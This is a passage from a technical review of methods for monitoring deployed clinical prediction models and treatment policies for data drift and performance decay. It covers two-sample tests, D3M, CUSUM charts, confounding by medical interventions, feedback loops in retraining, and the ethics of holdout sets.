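Many monitors therefore use only what is available immediately, which is the model's inputs and its predictions. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write both kinds of check in the same form. The monitor raises an alarm when

δ(P_ref, P_now) > ε

where P_ref is the distribution of the inputs or predictions in a reference period, P_now is the distribution in a recent period, δ is a measure of the distance between them, and ε is a threshold. Such checks are still unusual. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

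### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test is a way to set the threshold ε. It estimates how often two groups of patients would differ this much by chance if nothing had changed. A typical test has four steps:

1. Choose a reference group, such as last year's patients, and a recent group, such as the past two weeks' patients.
2. Compress each patient's record to a few numbers. One option is to use the model's own predicted risk, which reduces hundreds of inputs to one number.
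3. Calculate the distance between the two groups.
4. Pool the patients, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times. If only 12 of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.013.

A common distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

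Here x and x′ are patients in the reference group, y and y′ are patients in the recent group, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical patients and close to 0 for very different ones. If the average similarity is 0.8 within the reference group, 0.7 within the recent group and 0.6 between the groups, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the groups have the same distribution, MMD² is about 0. Dolin and colleagues note that MMD works well for data with many variables but depends on a good choice of k.

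The compression step determines which changes the test can detect. A test on predicted risks ignores any change that doesn't affect the predictions, which avoids many pointless alarms. But if the predicted risk rises from 10% to 20% for half of the patients and falls from 20% to 10% for the other half, the mix of risks stays the same and the test finds nothing.

Testers can also test each variable separately, without compression. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI after approval, applies the test to 34 variables and combines the results into a drift score. The score distinguished batches of a second hospital's patients from batches of the first hospital's with an AUROC of 0.82 at 25 patients per batch and 1.00 at 100 or more. However, the alarm threshold, which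 had been set using the first hospital's data, was too high to catch every batch from the second hospital unless batches had at least 500 patients. A lower threshold would have separated the two hospitals' batches perfectly at 100 patients. There were no false alarms in 100 batches from the first hospital, which by the rule of three is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3%.

### Harmless shifts that raise alarms and harmful ones that don't

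With enough patients, a two-sample test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose the average age of a hospital's patients rises by six months, and ages have a standard deviation of about 20 years. With 20,000 patients in each sample, the p-value is about 0.01, although a six-month difference is unlikely to affect a model's accuracy.

The opposite error, missing real decay, is more dangerous. In pure concept drift, the inputs stay the same but their relationship to outcomes changes. If bacteria become resistant to the usual antibiotic, for example, the model may give patients the same predicted risks as before, but more of them will die. No test on inputs or predictions can detect this, however many patients it includes.

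The mental-health simulation shows both errors. It tested 22 variables at every step, and some crossed the alarm threshold by chance before any drift had begun. Later alarms did not correspond to the size of the drift. Tests on the three variables that mattered most to the model found no significant change, and a check on all the variables together never raised an alarm.

Dolin and colleagues recommend treating a shift in the data and a loss of performance as separate hypotheses, and testing for a loss of performance only after finding a shift. This saves effort because only some of the tests need outcomes. But a hospital that looks for shifts using only inputs and predictions will never go on to test performance if the problem is concept drift.

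### The Toronto study

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that does not need outcome data. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network predicted whether each patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks, using 91 variables such as laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports.

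The team first compared several detectors on artificial changes to the data, such as added noise. The best one applied MMD to a model's predictions. They then tried it on real differences between groups of patients.

| Change | Detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more clearly in younger groups |
| Men compared with women | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
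| Move from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Move from academic to community hospitals | No |
| New high-sensitivity troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| First wave of COVID-19, April 2020 | Yes |

(BNP is a blood marker of heart failure, and D-dimer is a marker of blood clots. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two changes happened in 2015 and which in 2018.)

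The team found the April 2020 shift by running the detector every day on the previous 14 days of data. They chose 14 days because the average stay was just under two weeks. The COVID-19 results support using short windows, since a change that lasts a month can disappear in an average over the whole pandemic. But a short window contains fewer patients, so it can miss smaller changes.

The troponin result is harder to interpret. The model may have made little use of troponin, in which case the detector didn't need to flag the change. Or the change may have affected too few patients for the test to detect. The reported performance losses are for the shifts that the detector found, so they don't show whether it should have flagged this one.

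Some of the detected shifts came with large drops in AUROC for particular patient groups, and an average over all patients would have hidden much of this. AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the BNP and D-dimer changes. After the BNP change, it also fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system and 0.23 for mental and neurodevelopmental disorders. After the D-dimer change, it also fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases, 0.11 for cancers and 0.09 for circulatory diseases.

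These subgroup figures are probably less precise than they look. The study's margins of error appear to come from training the network five times with different random starting weights, so they don't account for the small number of patients in some groups. It is also unclear why ordering a heart-failure test more or less often would affect predictions for neurological patients in particular. With so many groups, some large drops could be due to chance.

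The team simulated updating the model between March 2019 and August 2020. Updating when a shift was detected worked better than updating on a fixed schedule or not updating at all. The best version tested for shift in 1,000 admissions at a time, used a p-value threshold of 0.01, and retrained on the previous 60 days of data.

The reported AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model is very hard to believe. If the updated model had an AUROC of 0.87, about the best that the original model achieved in any diagnostic group, the unchanged one would have had 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The figure is probably a misprint, so the study is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but not of how much. The team also seems to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months used to measure the gain, which would exaggerate it. Retraining needs outcomes even though the detector doesn't, so a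 hospital whose outcomes take a year to arrive could detect a shift long before it could retrain on the affected patients.

### D3M and disagreement between plausible models

A better monitor would raise an alarm only when a shift makes predictions worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to do this, called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. Their predictions mostly agree for patients like those in the training data, because the data determine the answer, but may disagree for unfamiliar patients.

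D3M has three steps:

1. **Train.** Fit a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each patient instead of a single one. The average of these outputs is the model's normal prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of familiar patients whom the network did not train on. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions, find the share of patients for whom each set disagrees with the normal prediction, and record the highest share. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
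3. **Monitor.** Calculate the same maximum for a batch of new patients, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a high quantile of the recorded values.

For a batch of m patients, the maximum disagreement rate is

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ}

where ȳᵢ is the normal prediction for patient i, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction in alternative set k, and the last term is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The alarm condition is φ_new ≥ Quantile₁₋α(φ₁, …, φ₁₀₀₀). For example, if α is 5% and 950 of the 1,000 recorded rates are below 9%, a new batch with a rate of 13% raises an alarm. The hospital doesn't need to keep the training data for this, which is a real advantage for privacy.

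Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on more than 200,000 general medical patients at seven hospitals, using a model that again predicted death within 14 days. In one test, they trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it in later six-month periods. Its performance barely changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while some of the other detectors raised many more. In the other test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell sharply, and D3M and all the other methods detected the shift. This was an easy test, since few hospitals would use a model trained only on younger adults for patients over 85.

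The results may also have a simpler explanation. To get enough variety, D3M draws each alternative prediction at random according to the predicted probabilities, so a patient with a 10% predicted risk of death is predicted to die in about 10% of the sets. If the normal prediction is survival for nearly everyone, the disagreement rate mostly tracks the average predicted risk. Mortality was 0.8% in the youngest group and 7.8% in the oldest, but it stayed between about 3% and 4.5% over time. D3M might therefore raise an alarm whenever patients are sicker, even if the model predicts their deaths well. Testing D3M on sicker patients whose deaths the model predicts well would show whether this happens.

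D3M was also noisy on small batches. On heart disease records from new hospitals, it detected the shift 69% of the time with 50 patients, but the rate varied greatly between training runs (standard deviation 33 percentage points). A simple classifier trained to tell old patients from new ones detected it 98% of the time. With 200 patients, D3M reached 99%. These figures include only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on familiar patients. A hospital could apply the same check before using D3M, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many runs failed it.

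An alarm from D3M is better read as a sign of unfamiliar patients than as proof of worse predictions. The mathematical guarantee covers an idealised version of D3M that searches every plausible model, and it assumes that there is no concept drift. To conclude that disagreement means worse predictions, it also requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the size of the shift and ε is the model's original error rate. This condition can't hold for any real shift, because the disagreement rate can't rise by more than κ. If κ is 0.2, for example, the rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points, but the condition requires more than 40. The argument does work in the other direction. If predictions get worse without concept drift, some plausible model will disagree with the original one more than before.

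Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if plausible models can disagree as much about familiar patients as about new ones, D3M detects a harmful shift about as rarely as it raises false alarms. Adding patients doesn't help, but a more accurate original model makes this failure less likely.

A newer method, CALD, applies a related idea to networks that make predictions for a new dataset without retraining. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly adjust part of the network so that it contradicts its own predictions for the new patients while staying correct on a small set of familiar patients with known outcomes. If the network can easily do both, the new patients are probably unfamiliar. CALD's false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration rounds, so 99 rounds at the 5% level give a limit of 6%. This limit doesn't cover the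 main benchmark results, for which the team chose a setting using data known to be shifted. The proof that CALD detects harmful shifts applies only to extreme ones, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets the team checked. The practical evidence is stronger than the theory, as CALD did well in tests on 14 datasets.

### Adding a few known outcomes

Even a small number of known outcomes can reveal concept drift, which tests on inputs alone can't detect. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that methods that use no outcomes need assumptions that are difficult to check. Their method uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes and a few real outcomes to correct the predictions.

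Suppose a diagnostic model has an error rate of 8% on 1,000 patients when it is scored against guesses of their true diagnoses. Doctors then review the charts of 50 other patients and find an error rate of 14%, where the guesses would have given 10%. The corrected error rate is 8% + (14% − 10%) = 12%. This estimate is unbiased even if the guesses are poor, though poor guesses make it less precise.

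This is well suited to diagnoses that a specialist can confirm from the chart within days. It is less useful for survival at 90 days, because no one can check the outcome before it happens. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on images, language models and telecommunications.

The method raises an alarm when the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by a set margin, so a long good record can delay the alarm. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 20%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the average takes another 50 weeks to reach the limit, even if every outcome is known. A hospital could avoid this by restarting the average regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

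### False alarms from repeated tests

A hospital that tests 20 models every week at the 5% level should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week, or about 52 a year, even if nothing changes. If each alarm takes a day to investigate, staff will probably soon stop investigating them properly. Testing several variables or patient groups for each model produces even more false alarms.

| Remedy | False alarms with 20 unchanged models | Main cost |
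|---|---|---|
| None | One a week | Staff time and lost trust |
| Divide the 5% level by 20 (Bonferroni correction) | One every 20 weeks | About twice as many patients needed to detect the same shift |
| Require alarms in two separate weeks in a row | One every 20 weeks | At least a week's delay |
| Limit the share of alarms that are false | At least one in at most 5% of weeks | Strong evidence needed when only one model has changed |
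| Limit the chance that a model ever raises a false alarm to 5% | At most one expected over all the models' lifetimes | Slower detection |

Requiring two alarms in a row works only if the tests use different patients. The Toronto monitor ran daily on a 14-day window, so consecutive tests shared 13 days of data, and a chance fluctuation in one would usually appear in the next.

For the fourth remedy, Dolin and colleagues suggest two procedures, SAFFRON and e-BH. SAFFRON adjusts the threshold as tests arrive one after another. e-BH uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. With 20 models and a 5% limit, a single model needs an e-value of at least 400 to raise an alarm, but two models can both raise alarms if each has an e-value of at least 200. e-BH therefore suits a hospital that expects a new laboratory system to affect several models at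 once. The Bonferroni correction is simpler and probably good enough for most hospitals, as long as the batches are large.

The best remedy also depends on how much harm a missed shift could do. An alarm can require strong evidence if the model only orders a dietitian's patient list, but if it sets vasopressor doses, finding a fault a week earlier is worth a few extra false alarms.

### FAMOS and hospitals with few cases

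Small hospitals struggle most to detect shifts because they may see only 25 relevant patients in a fortnight. Combining data from several hospitals would help, but privacy rules often prevent them from sharing records. In federated monitoring, each hospital instead analyses its own data and shares only summaries.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this kind of monitoring at two NHS trusts, using past chest X-rays and two commercial AI products. The system comes from Newton's Tree, a company whose staff are among the study's authors. It processed 898 X-rays at one site and 564 at the other, and results reached a shared dashboard in an average of 20 seconds.

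The monitoring system FAMOS compresses each image to 27 numbers and flags unusual images. It also keeps a running total of evidence that the AI has started to report a finding, such as a mass, much more or less often than expected for the patients' age and sex. Finally, it tracks how often radiology staff accept the AI's answers.

The image check flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first site, and most of these had real problems such as poor positioning. This is useful for quality control, but the number flagged does not show whether there was drift, because the method sets its threshold so that slightly under 10% of the reference images exceed it. The check on the AI's findings produced four alarms. Each chart had a false alarm rate of about 5%, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for running many charts, so 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average. Testing only 20 findings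 for each product, for both increases and decreases, would require that many charts.

At the second site, acceptance of the AI's answers rose from about 71% in the first of ten sessions to about 83% in the last, according to the fitted model. The readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned to tell when the AI was right. The study had no confirmed diagnoses, so its data can't be used to determine which explanation is correct. No individual reader's behaviour changed enough to raise an alarm.

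The second site's results for images and findings are missing because the system deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted it. The mistake is easy to fix, but it could be serious in real use because an investigation may begin months after a problem.

FAMOS shows that a shared dashboard is practical, but it analyses each site's data separately, so a small hospital is no more likely to detect a shift than it would be alone. Hospitals could fix this by combining their test results. Suppose five hospitals use the same product and each finds a change in the same direction with a one-sided p-value of 0.10. None would raise an alarm on its own. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score, here 1.28, adds the scores and divides by the square root of the number of hospitals. The result is 1.28 × 5/√5 = 2.87, or a p-value of about 0.002. Each hospital would share only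 one number. The method works well for a faulty software update that affects every hospital, but the effect of a new scanner at one hospital would be hidden by the results from the other four.

### Monitoring a treatment policy

Most of these methods were designed for models that make one prediction per patient. They would need some additions to monitor a policy that chooses a series of treatments, because each treatment also affects which state the patient reaches next. The AI Clinician, which has 750 patient states and 25 combinations of doses, is one such policy.

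The monitor should record how often patients reach unfamiliar states. Counting visits to each state isn't enough, because the AI Clinician's clustering method assigns every patient to the nearest of the 750 states, however poor the match. The monitor should also record each patient's distance from the centre of the assigned state. If that distance exceeded a set limit for 1% of patients in the original data but exceeds it for 6% of this month's patients, the policy is choosing doses for many people unlike those it learned from.

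Monitoring should also track how often the policy recommends each action. Suppose it recommended a vasopressor at 30% of decision points during testing and now does so at 45%. Patients may be sicker, new blood pressure monitors may read too low, or the policy's earlier doses may be causing more low blood pressure. Comparing recommendations within each state helps narrow down the cause. The AI Clinician always recommends the same doses in the same state, so a change within a state means someone has altered the software. If only the mix of states has changed, the cause lies in the patients, the measurements or the effects of treatment. Monitoring should separately count recommended actions that clinicians rarely chose in the same state, because the evidence for them was weak from the start.

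A hospital can detect decay sooner with a treatment policy than with a model that predicts death at 90 days, because the patient's next state is known after four hours. The hospital can check whether patients still move between states as often as they did in the original data. If blood pressure used to recover in 70% of patients after a certain dose and now recovers in 50%, the effect of treatment may have changed. This check would reveal some concept drift, but not a change that affects survival without affecting the recorded states.

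The random splits in a two-sample test should keep each patient's decisions together, because those decisions aren't independent. Choosing the reference data is harder. A new policy is supposed to treat patients differently from how clinicians do, so a comparison with clinicians' records will show a shift even if everything is working. Using the policy's own first few months as the reference avoids this, but any fault present from the first day then becomes part of the baseline. A hospital should therefore keep both comparisons, and have doctors check the differences from clinicians' records before accepting the first months as a reference.

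## Detecting decay from outcomes the policy affects

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can count a model's errors, which reveals concept drift that label-free methods miss. But if the model's predictions lead to treatment, the treatment changes the outcomes, and a simple count can be badly wrong.

### The cumulative-sum chart

In the simple case, predictions don't affect outcomes and the hospital learns every outcome quickly. A standard tool is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) control chart, which adds up each period's excess errors:

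Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − e₀ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here eₜ is the number of errors in week t, e₀ is the number expected, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and h is the limit. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of weeks with few errors can't offset a later increase.

Suppose a model normally makes 5 errors a week and k is 1, so each week adds the number of errors minus 6. From week 5 on, the true rate is 8 errors a week.

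| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Total S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 12 |

With a limit of 5, the alarm comes in week 7, and with a limit of 10, it comes in week 10. But the lower limit also gives more false alarms. If the model never got worse and errors occurred at random, the lower limit would give a false alarm about every 44 weeks, and the higher one about every six years. A rule that looked at each week separately and required more than 10 errors would have missed the change.

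Late outcomes delay the alarm further. If the outcome is survival at 90 days, the week 7 alarm comes in about week 20. Plotting each outcome as soon as it is known would bias the chart toward deaths. A hospital learns of a death at once but can't confirm 90-day survival until day 90, so the only known outcomes among recent patients would be deaths. The hospital should therefore plot each week's patients only once all their outcomes are known, or use a method designed for survival times.

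### When treatment makes a good alert look bad

Suppose a sepsis model raises 200 alerts, and 100 of those patients would go into septic shock without extra treatment. The model's positive predictive value is therefore 50%. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 60 of the 100 cases. The records then contain 40 cases of shock among 200 alerts, so positive predictive value appears to have fallen to 20%. A control chart tracking this value would raise an alarm, even though the drop was caused by doctors successfully treating patients the model had flagged.

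The monitoring chart can also show better performance when patients do worse. If bacteria become resistant and treatment prevents only 20 cases, the records show 80 cases, and the apparent positive predictive value doubles to 40%.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call this problem *confounding medical interventions*. Their motivating example is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) for sepsis, whose alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often.

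*Self-fulfilling predictions* have the opposite effect, making a harmful model look accurate. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die, so the doctors withhold intensive treatment and the patient dies. The prediction counts as correct even if treatment would have saved the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines this problem.

A model can also prevent the hospital from ever seeing an outcome. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates using three models that flag laboratory tests as having predictable results. If doctors cancel the flagged tests, nobody learns whether the results really were predictable. Here the hospital can easily correct for this by letting a random tenth of the flagged tests go ahead and counting each result ten times. Those patients only get a test that their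 doctor had already ordered.

### Retraining on altered records

A hospital that sees the apparent fall to 20% may retrain the model on recent records, and the new version will then predict a 20% risk for such patients. If the alert threshold is 30%, the model will no longer issue alerts for them, and their rate of shock will return to 50%.

A retrained model can also settle on a score that matches observed outcomes but understates the patient's untreated risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, where doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts milder treatment that keeps the true risk at 30%. The score is then perfectly calibrated, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

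In a simulation by the same team, the costs of retraining on altered records rose sharply over time because the new scores underestimated risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop and warns that its effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

The choice of training records can reduce the damage. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a review by Guan and colleagues, cites work in which retraining on the full history was more robust to feedback loops than updating on recent data alone. This is probably because the full history includes patients treated before the model existed. Those records become outdated, so retraining on them only postpones the problem.

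### Monitoring the patients who were not treated

Designers of a monitor need to define its causal question before choosing a statistical method. They might ask whether the model still predicts what would happen without extra treatment, or whether patients still do better because of the alert, and the answers can differ for the same model.

The extra treatment didn't alter outcomes for patients who received only standard care, but these patients are mostly low-risk, so their rate of shock underestimates the rate all patients would have had without extra treatment. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients trigger an alert and would have a 50% risk of shock without extra treatment, while the other 800 would have a 5% risk. Doctors give extra treatment to 80% of the first group and 5% of the second. That leaves standard care for 40 patients with alerts, of whom 20 go into shock, and 760 without alerts,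 of whom 38 do. Their overall rate is 58 in 800, or about 7%, but the rate across all 1,000 would have been 14% if none had received extra treatment.

Weighting can correct this, as in off-policy evaluation. Dividing each group's cases by its chance of being left untreated gives 20/0.2 + 38/0.95 = 140 cases in 1,000. But the weights become very large if doctors treat almost every patient with an alert. The correct weights also change as doctors' trust in the model changes, so earlier estimates of them may be wrong.

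Feng and colleagues (2022) avoid weights by monitoring *conditional* performance, the outcome rate among untreated patients at each level of predicted risk. In the example, 20 of the 40 untreated patients with alerts go into shock, which gives the correct rate of 50%. On average, the rate would be the same whether doctors treated half of the patients with alerts or nine-tenths.

This works under either of two assumptions:

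- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk (and the same values of any other recorded factors used), treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it.
- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use information that nobody records, but the resulting error stays the same over time.

The second assumption is weaker in a useful way. If doctors leave untreated the patients who look well, perhaps only 25% of the untreated patients with alerts go into shock, when the true risk is 50%. In symbols,

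E[Y(0) | q] − E[Y(0) | q, untreated] = h(q)

where Y(0) is the outcome without extra treatment, q is the predicted risk, and h(q) is the error, here 25 percentage points. If h(q) stays constant, a fall from 25% to 15% among the untreated still reveals a true fall of 10 points. The monitor can't tell how accurate the model is, but it can detect change.

Neither assumption is safe in a hospital. Doctors often respond to signs that are missing from the record, which violates the first. The second fails if doctors get better at spotting the patients who need treatment, or start to distrust the model and rely more on their own judgement.

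### What the experiments found

Feng's team built a CUSUM chart for this purpose. Its alarm limit adjusts as patients arrive, to keep the total chance of a false alarm near a chosen level. In simulations, the chance of a false alarm exceeded that level when the model's initial performance was estimated from too few patients, but fell toward it as that number grew.

The most important simulation varied how much clinicians trusted the model. In the extreme case, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model had decayed mostly for high-risk patients, this level of trust greatly delayed the alarm, because few of those patients remained untreated. When the decay also affected low-risk patients, trust made little difference. Monitoring only untreated patients is therefore least effective at detecting decay among the patients clinicians treat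 in response to a trusted alert.

The team also violated the second assumption by making clinicians rely more on an unrecorded risk factor at the moment the model decayed. This reduced power, the chance of detecting the decay, by 30%. The team considers this timing unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model gets worse. But clinicians could notice a sudden failure quickly, and their response would make it harder for the monitor to detect.

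Continually retraining the model also delayed alarms. After a large shift, the median alarm came 80 patients later. After a small shift, the alarm rate dropped below 50%, often because retraining had fixed the model before an alarm was raised. The team warns against using the same patients for both retraining and monitoring, because this breaks the chart's statistical assumptions.

Their test on real records used 2,434 surgical patients and a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. The test demonstrates the chart reasonably well but is weak evidence that the model had decayed. The false alarm probability was 20%, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs during the pandemic. This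 new practice could have altered which patients went untreated, setting off the alarm even if the model's accuracy stayed the same. Doctors also weren't using the model, so the test didn't include the feedback that the method is meant to handle.

### Choosing what to monitor

A second study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares six ways to monitor a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. (It also renames the problem *interfering medical interventions*, because a prediction isn't strictly a confounder.) Clinicians can book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. The six procedures are the three checks below, each using either ordinary records or data from patients whose follow-up was assigned at random.

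| What the chart checks | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with randomised follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above set limits | No hidden confounding, and every type of patient sometimes gets each option | Every type of patient sometimes gets each option |
| Predictive values stay above limits in each named subgroup | Same | Same |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any group | No hidden confounding | None |

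The team simulated 12 kinds of decay. Among the procedures that adjusted for follow-up, the third check was consistently the most powerful. Randomisation helped only when the decay affected patients who got an appointment. When it affected those who didn't, detection was faster with ordinary records because they contained more such patients. The team concludes that the third check with ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model.

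That conclusion is convenient for hospitals because it means they don't need to randomise, but it holds only if there is no hidden confounding, which the simulations assumed. The check is also strict enough to raise an alarm about a model that was slightly miscalibrated from the start.

A naive chart, which ignored the effect of follow-up, detected decay faster than any other procedure when the decay affected every patient, but only because the apparent positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began using the model. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Every simulation included real decay, so the comparison doesn't show how often each procedure would raise a false alarm about a model that hadn't decayed.

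### TREWS in use

These questions are hard to answer for a real alert such as TREWS. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it and Bayesian Health sells it. The FDA (2026) cleared it in April. The cleared device's 115 inputs include medications and consult orders, so a doctor's response to one flag can change the next prediction as well as the outcome.

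*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes two years of TREWS data from five hospitals. The system raised 31,591 alerts, and clinicians evaluated 89% of them, mostly within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the evaluated alerts. These evaluations avoid most of the wait for outcomes, but they come from clinicians who have just seen the alert. If clinicians came to trust TREWS more and confirmed more borderline cases, its measured precision would rise even if its predictions were no better.

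The evidence that TREWS helps patients is encouraging but has a similar weakness. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports on 6,877 patients with sepsis. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1). The review notes that clinicians' responses were not randomised. Quick responses may be more common on well-staffed wards, and good staffing would also lower mortality. But clinicians may also respond fastest to the most obviously ill patients, which would make TREWS look less effective than it is.

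### Recording what a treatment policy recommended and what doctors did

For a policy that recommends treatments, the monitor has to separate the recommendation from the treatment. The hospital should record, at each decision point:

- the patient's state, the policy's version and its recommendation
- whether the clinician saw the recommendation
- what the patient actually received, and when
- the reason for any override

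The most important thing to record about an override is the doctor's reason. Suppose a policy recommends a vasopressor for 200 patients and doctors override it for 50, of whom 45 survive. That survival rate is weak evidence against the policy if the doctors' usual reason was that the patient looked well and was passing urine normally, because those patients would probably have survived either way. Recording the reason lets a tester adjust for part of the confounding that would otherwise be hidden. If the menu of reasons includes "other", doctors will probably choose it often, so somebody has to read a sample of the charts.

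With such records, a hospital can model treatment explicitly. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates a patient's risk under specified treatments, including statins and blood pressure drugs started during follow-up. It models changes after the first recorded visit causally and everything before that visit only predictively. The paper acknowledges that this split raises difficult questions.

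Sometimes a hospital can also learn about an alert's effect by comparing patients on either side of its threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) considers a model that keeps changing, where patients get an intervention if and only if their predicted risk reaches the current threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so if 9% of those just above it die and 12% of those just below it do, the intervention probably saves about 3 in 100 patients near the threshold. The comparison doesn't measure the effect on patients at much higher risk, and it is harder to interpret when doctors use their own judgement, as they usually do.

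### Holdouts and their ethical cost

Randomisation removes the need to guess why doctors treated some patients and not others. In a holdout, a random group of patients receives usual care without the score. Their records show risk without the model's influence, so the hospital can use them to monitor and retrain the model.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated how large a holdout should be for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin. A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate for everyone but deprives more women of the current one. If about 400,000 women become pregnant over five years, the best holdout is about 10,000 by one method and 13,000 by another. The researchers advise erring on the large side, because total harm rises faster when the holdout is too small.

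The women held out would still receive aspirin under ordinary guidelines. By the study's figures, holding out 10,000 women would cause roughly 15 to 35 extra cases, out of about 8,200 in the whole population. The true number may be lower, because the formula seems to treat aspirin as preventing 63% of cases when the text gives a reduction of 37%. But some of the women held out would still be harmed for the benefit of others.

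Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways to choose patients for a hold-out set. A simple random sample gives the best data, but asking for consent would bias the sample. Volunteers consent, but they differ from other patients. Randomising whole hospitals or regions gives neighbours the same care, but makes that care depend on where patients live.

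They find a holdout easier to defend for a Scottish score that predicts emergency admission within a year, because doctors have time and many other sources of information. For the Epic sepsis model, they call a holdout "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", because a patient whose sepsis is missed can die within hours.

The second judgement is too strong as a general rule because it assumes that the alert works. Version 1 of the Epic model did so poorly in validation that a randomised comparison with usual care would have been easy to justify. Once good evidence shows that an alert saves lives, withholding it from patients at random is much harder to defend. Chislett and colleagues accept that real uncertainty may exist when a model is first introduced, which makes its introduction the best time to randomise.

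In a staggered introduction, every site eventually gets the tool, but in random order, so testers can compare sites with and without it in the same month. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial of this kind in Wales, for a model that predicts emergency admissions. The comparison ends when the last site gets the tool, so it can miss decay that begins years later.

### Randomised designs in live use

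Hospitals have begun to run randomised trials of warning systems in routine care. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) reports a pragmatic trial that randomised clusters of patients, not individuals. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a cluster-randomised trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert at one centre in Thailand. In the alert group, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Only three of the 11 studies in the review assessed clinical outcomes in practice rather than diagnostic accuracy alone.

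These trials are much better evidence than before-and-after comparisons that an alert helps, but they don't test whether a monitor would detect if the alert stopped helping. The evidence for Feng's charts and Haidar-Wehbe's holdouts comes from simulations and past records.

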